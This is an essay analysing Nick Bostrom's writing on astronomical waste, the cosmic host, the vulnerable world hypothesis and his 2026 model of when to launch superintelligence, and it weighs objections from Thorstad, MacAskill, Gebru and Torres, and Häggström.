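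The story of ThermoRex, the space heater with the fortune, is a partial exception. Its trustees spend many millions trying to benefit it, but a heater has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it. They solve this by giving it a mind. Eventually it can speak and becomes an international celebrity, and a Goodreads reviewer describes it as sentient. It is unclear whether the trustees have benefited the heater or made somebody new out of its parts. ThermoRex had no memories to keep, unlike Joe Bloggs, who could keep his while he slowly turned into Haydn.

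The story raises a question that the calculations in "Astronomical Waste" leave out, which is whether creating a happy new mind is good even if the old heater gains nothing. On an impersonal view, the new mind adds value either way. On a person-affecting view, the trustees had no duty to create it, though they would have duties towards it once it existed. Bostrom also broadens the book's concern through other non-human characters, the fox and pig who try to end suffering in the forest. In a footnote he compares people who want to preserve predators with visiting aliens who want to preserve human death squads.

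Davis's complaint is still persuasive, because neither the heater nor the animals show what life would be like in a society of copied minds running at a thousand times human speed. The lecturer's worries about purpose might apply to emulations of human brains, but they may be irrelevant to a mind designed without a need for purpose.

### Whether the cosmos is ours to use

Both "Astronomical Waste" and *Superintelligence* treat distant resources as wasted unless our descendants use them. Bostrom (2024) questions this in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powers whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations in a very large universe, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. If these powers share norms, we may have moral and practical reasons to respect them,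 as a guest follows the rules of someone else's house.

A superintelligence built on Earth should then be a good citizen of the cosmos as well as a servant of humanity. The norms might let it use only "a certain portion" of the resources within its reach for its own purposes. Bostrom adds that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong, though he had once reduced the utilitarian's task to the slogan "Minimize existential risk!".

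He also observes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, whereas a total utilitarian who valued each galaxy equally would be indifferent. If human values do level off in this way, people can leave most of the cosmos to others and lose little themselves, for the same reason that they could accept 0.01% in the bargain with digital minds.

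However, humans have had no known contact with the cosmic host, and Bostrom offers no way to find out what its norms require. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong post, argues that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge. Bostrom's paper gives some reason for humility about claiming the cosmic endowment, but little guidance on how much of it we should leave unclaimed.

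### Survival and flourishing

"Astronomical Waste" became an early source for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its best-known defenders, argued in his "Better Futures" essays (2025) that longtermists should pay more attention to how good the future will be if we survive. He treats the future's expected value as the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do.

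Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and survivors would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. With these numbers, there is 36 times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival.

In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a rich, free and peaceful world could still miss most of the value within reach. They think one serious moral mistake, for example about digital minds or the use of distant galaxies, might be enough to cause this. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers some such failures, since a future that permanently reached only a tenth of its potential could count as a flawed realisation. But his 2003 paper merely assumed that future lives would be worth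 living. *Deep Utopia* examines what would make them better than that, though Bostrom says less than MacAskill about what people could do now to bring about such a future.

### Two objections

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the value of reducing existential risk in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to complete only four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that only to five, because the later dangers would remain. If the risk were 1% a century, the expected number would rise from 99 to 100. In this model, even perfect safety this century adds only one expected century, which would contain far fewer than 10⁵⁸ lives. People who think the risk is high must therefore show that it will soon fall very low and stay there before they can multiply a reduction in it by the size of the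 whole endowment.

The best reply to Thorstad is that humanity might become lastingly safe. Newberry thinks this looks achievable, and notes that safety could add hundreds of millions of years to our future, while disaster can remove only the years we would otherwise expect. If there is just a 1% chance that a humanity which survives this century will be secure for the next billion years, survival is worth at least 100,000 centuries on average, and reducing the risk now by one percentage point is worth 1,000 centuries. This exceeds Thorstad's limit of one century, but it relies on a guess about the distant future that nobody can test. The case for preventing extinction remains strong despite his objection, but the case for treating 10⁵⁸ as the amount at stake is much weaker.

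The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the utopian aim itself. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they group transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia helps AI companies justify building systems too general to test properly, while marginalised people bear the harm. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town*, Sirius quotes Torres on Bostrom's use of a 1% chance of 10⁵² digital lifetimes. Even at 1%, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰, so almost any present harm looks small by comparison.

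Bostrom can point out that he has not asked anyone to impose one vision of the good. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) aimed for an inclusive future that would appeal widely and take account of every being whose interests were at stake. They looked for policies that people with very different values could support. But they described the interests they wanted to accommodate as those of "influential actors", and Gebru and Torres worry mainly about people without influence.

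"Astronomical Waste" contains a better answer. If the long-run future matters as much as Bostrom thinks, a company has almost no reason to hurry and a very strong reason to test its systems first, even if that takes decades. A developer who cites the endowment to excuse haste has misread the argument. However, the argument does not rule out a harm that would make the distant future safer, because a total utilitarian would still accept it. In such cases, Gebru and Torres are right to want protections for living people that no estimate of future lives can override.

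## Whether Bostrom changed his mind about catastrophe

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he mostly considers delays of months or years, and finds that people now alive might gain from launching superintelligence even if it were quite likely to kill them. *Deep Utopia* came out between the two papers, and several journalists have asked whether Bostrom, known for warning that AI could be catastrophic, has changed his mind.

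Bostrom might have changed his subject, his estimate of the risk, or his view of how much risk is worth taking. Any of these could change without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

### The vulnerable world and the change of subject

Five years before *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom published one of his bleakest papers, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

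His main example is an atom bomb that is easier to make. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, a single angry person could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have stopped everyone who tried.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would choose destruction. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as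 the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

A black ball could also cause catastrophe without lone killers. Two great powers might each gain by striking first, or millions of people might each do a little harm, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom doubted that restricting research or changing people's motives would be enough. He thought a general solution would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and he described an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. He also warned that such powers could help a tyrant.

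*Deep Utopia* begins after people have dealt with all this. A world governed well enough to count as solved must already have left the semi-anarchic condition, aligned its AI and settled how to treat digital minds. In a 2024 interview with WIRED, Bostrom explained why he started there. The ways AI could go wrong were by then getting much more attention, from both AI companies and politicians, but thinking about what happens if people avoid those dangers had not deepened as much. This is a reason to write about success even if success is no more likely than before.

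Bostrom also continued to discuss the dangers. His 2024 conversation with Clearer Thinking was meant to be about utopia, but nearly half of it is about surveillance, AI governance, global coordination and the vulnerable world, according to the timings in The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

*Deep Utopia* was a change of subject for one book, and in 2025 Bostrom returned to governance with "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything human minds can. He proposed that private companies should develop it under rules set by governments, while people and countries around the world could buy shares in those companies. He called the model imperfect, but thought it more practical and more inclusive than a secret national project like the one that built the atom bomb,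 especially if AGI arrives soon. The proposal addresses how people outside the leading companies and countries would get a share of the gains, a problem that Bostrom assumes is solved in *Deep Utopia*.

### His estimate of the risk

Commentators began to suggest that Bostrom had changed his mind about catastrophe in the year the book appeared. NonZero Newsletter (2024) titled one part of Robert Wright's conversation with Bostrom "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?", and Big Technology Podcast suggested that he had in its headline, *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine*. In WIRED in May 2026, Levy called the timing paper "quite a leap" from Bostrom's earlier dark musings and asked what had changed.

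Bostrom replied that he calls himself "a fretful optimist". He was excited about how much AI could improve human life, and he considered this consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* had used the same label in September 2025, when it quoted him as saying "the goal is full unemployment". When Levy objected that extinction would also prevent anyone else from being born, Bostrom said he had "obviously been very concerned with that", but that the timing paper was about a different question.

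The written record mostly supports Bostrom's own account. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covered disasters of every kind, and he has mostly avoided giving one for AI alone. In the timing paper, he runs his calculations for starting risks from 1% to 99% without saying which is right. Even a hostile reader, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, concludes in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom has not backed off from his view that superintelligence built too early could plausibly cause human extinction.

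Bostrom does seem to have raised one estimate, the likelihood of a permanent ban on advanced AI. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed the technology. He had begun to worry that the new concern about its risks might go too far and lead to a permanent ban, which he still thought unlikely but less so than a year earlier. Such a ban could count as an existential catastrophe under his 2013 definition, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. He could therefore become more worried about a ban without becoming less worried about AI itself, a position that doesn't fit easily into journalists' division of people into doomers and optimists.

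### Surgery or Russian roulette

The timing paper is better evidence that Bostrom will now accept more risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. His reason is that 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He told Levy that arguments like those in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) had "irked" him, because everyone was even more likely to die if nobody built superintelligence.

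Bostrom takes the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Much of his other writing is about these subjects.

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of existing people if the chance of doom is below

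1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk.

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life expectancy today, so m₀ is 1/40. He supposes that superintelligence would produce medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The formula also accounts for changes in the quality of life.

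| Life expectancy after success | Life is half as good | Life is equally good | Life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | No risk is worth taking | 33% | 67% |

*Deep Utopia* is in effect a book about q₁, the quality of life after superintelligence. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, q₁ determines whether it is worth having at all. If it adds 1,400 years, q₁ barely affects the threshold, because so much extra life outweighs a large loss of quality. The threshold would change much only if people's lives became almost worthless, or worse than death.

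Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using a rate from health economics. At that rate a person would refuse the coin flip, but without discounting, the 97% threshold would fall only to about 93%. A person who thinks 1,400 years are not enormously better than 80 would need a much steeper rate.

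### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, because safety research can lower the risk while people wait. In the next model, the chance of doom starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, while people go on dying of other causes. Expected life is longest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the result is zero or negative. The formula amounts to a rule that people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, another year of ordinary deaths costs more than another year of safety work saves. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, the rule gives these results:

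| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay before launch is short when safety work progresses rapidly, because the work is soon done, and also when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. Long waits make sense only between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high. Bostrom describes the typical delay as a single-digit number of years. But if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

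The model differs most sharply from "Astronomical Waste" in how much delay it accepts for the sake of safety. When the risk is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile in this model only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. A one-point reduction therefore justifies a delay of about six months, compared with ten million years in the 2003 paper. Bostrom did not need to change his mind about AI to reach the new figure, because he had changed whom he counted, from everyone who might ever live in 2003 to only people who are already alive and may soon die in 2026.

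Other assumptions change the length of the wait. People who care less about distant years have less reason to hurry towards a very long life, although they may have more reason to hurry if life after the launch would be much better. People who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait or less to lose. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, which would favour a longer wait. He cites the study of elderly hospital patients that he had used in 2008.

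Better medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. This possibility deserves more space than he gives it, because his case for haste depends on people having no other way to avoid dying soon. He treats success in longevity research as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

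### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing of a pause also matters, and Bostrom sums up his view of it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A pause is therefore most useful after developers can build AGI but before they deploy it fully. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach that point sooner.

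In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. They should launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are crude enough that a system with a 20% chance of causing doom passes four times out of five, so developers could easily mistake it for a much safer one. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge will let the results affect their decision.

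He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, and a temporary halt might become permanent. The semi-anarchic condition explains much of this list, because a world that cannot police itself or coordinate will find it hard to stop everyone at once. In 2019 Bostrom presented stronger policing and global governance as possible remedies for a vulnerable world, but in 2026 he counts the apparatus needed to enforce a pause among its dangers. He recognised the danger of tyranny in both papers, but he is now more willing to use it as an argument against a particular restriction.

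These arguments do not depend on the person-affecting perspective. A permanent ban or a global tyranny would also be terrible for future generations, so someone who cares about the very long run could accept "swift to harbor" too. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely each failure is, so his list cannot show that a pause would be worse than no pause.

### The objections

One commenter on the paper put a case to Bostrom in which someone kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, which is an improvement under the simple model. The victims gain nothing, whereas everyone faces the same odds in a launch. But the killing would still be monstrous if the killer gave everyone the same odds by drawing lots to choose the survivors. The killing would leave about 240 million people to carry on, while a failed launch would leave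 nobody. The model leaves out both the wrongness of the killing and the loss of humanity's future, so it isn't a sufficient basis for deciding what to do.

Bostrom told critics that he did not claim the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more complex view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories have votes. He had examined the impersonal perspective separately in 2003 and 2013, and he thought it even further from how governments make decisions. This is a good defence of studying one perspective at a time, but it also means that the 97% figure can't be read as the risk Bostrom would accept.

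Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones to a future that may never come. The complaint has some force because Bostrom does not always repeat the limitation where it matters. He writes in his conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only for people who already exist. Human extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would leave no one behind. However, Bostrom also says there that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

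Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but he argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for grandparents, which favours speed. Häggström cares about future generations as well, and nothing in the model cancels that out. He suspects that most people, if offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, would think the question mad. He offers no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were dying. But if he is even roughly right, most of the people whose interests the model describes would refuse the bargain.

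Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström does not ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom's own analogy to surgery supports him. A surgeon may believe that an operation would improve a patient's life expectancy, but the patient still decides whether to have it. A company that launched superintelligence because its calculations favored doing so would be making that decision for eight billion people without asking them.

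Häggström fears that AI executives will treat the paper as permission to rush. Bostrom has since defended the paper's main result, telling Levy that developing AI would seem to raise the life expectancy of people now alive, "even if it is quite risky". But executives who followed the whole paper would also have to be ready to slow down once they could build AGI, and to let safety tests affect when they deployed it.
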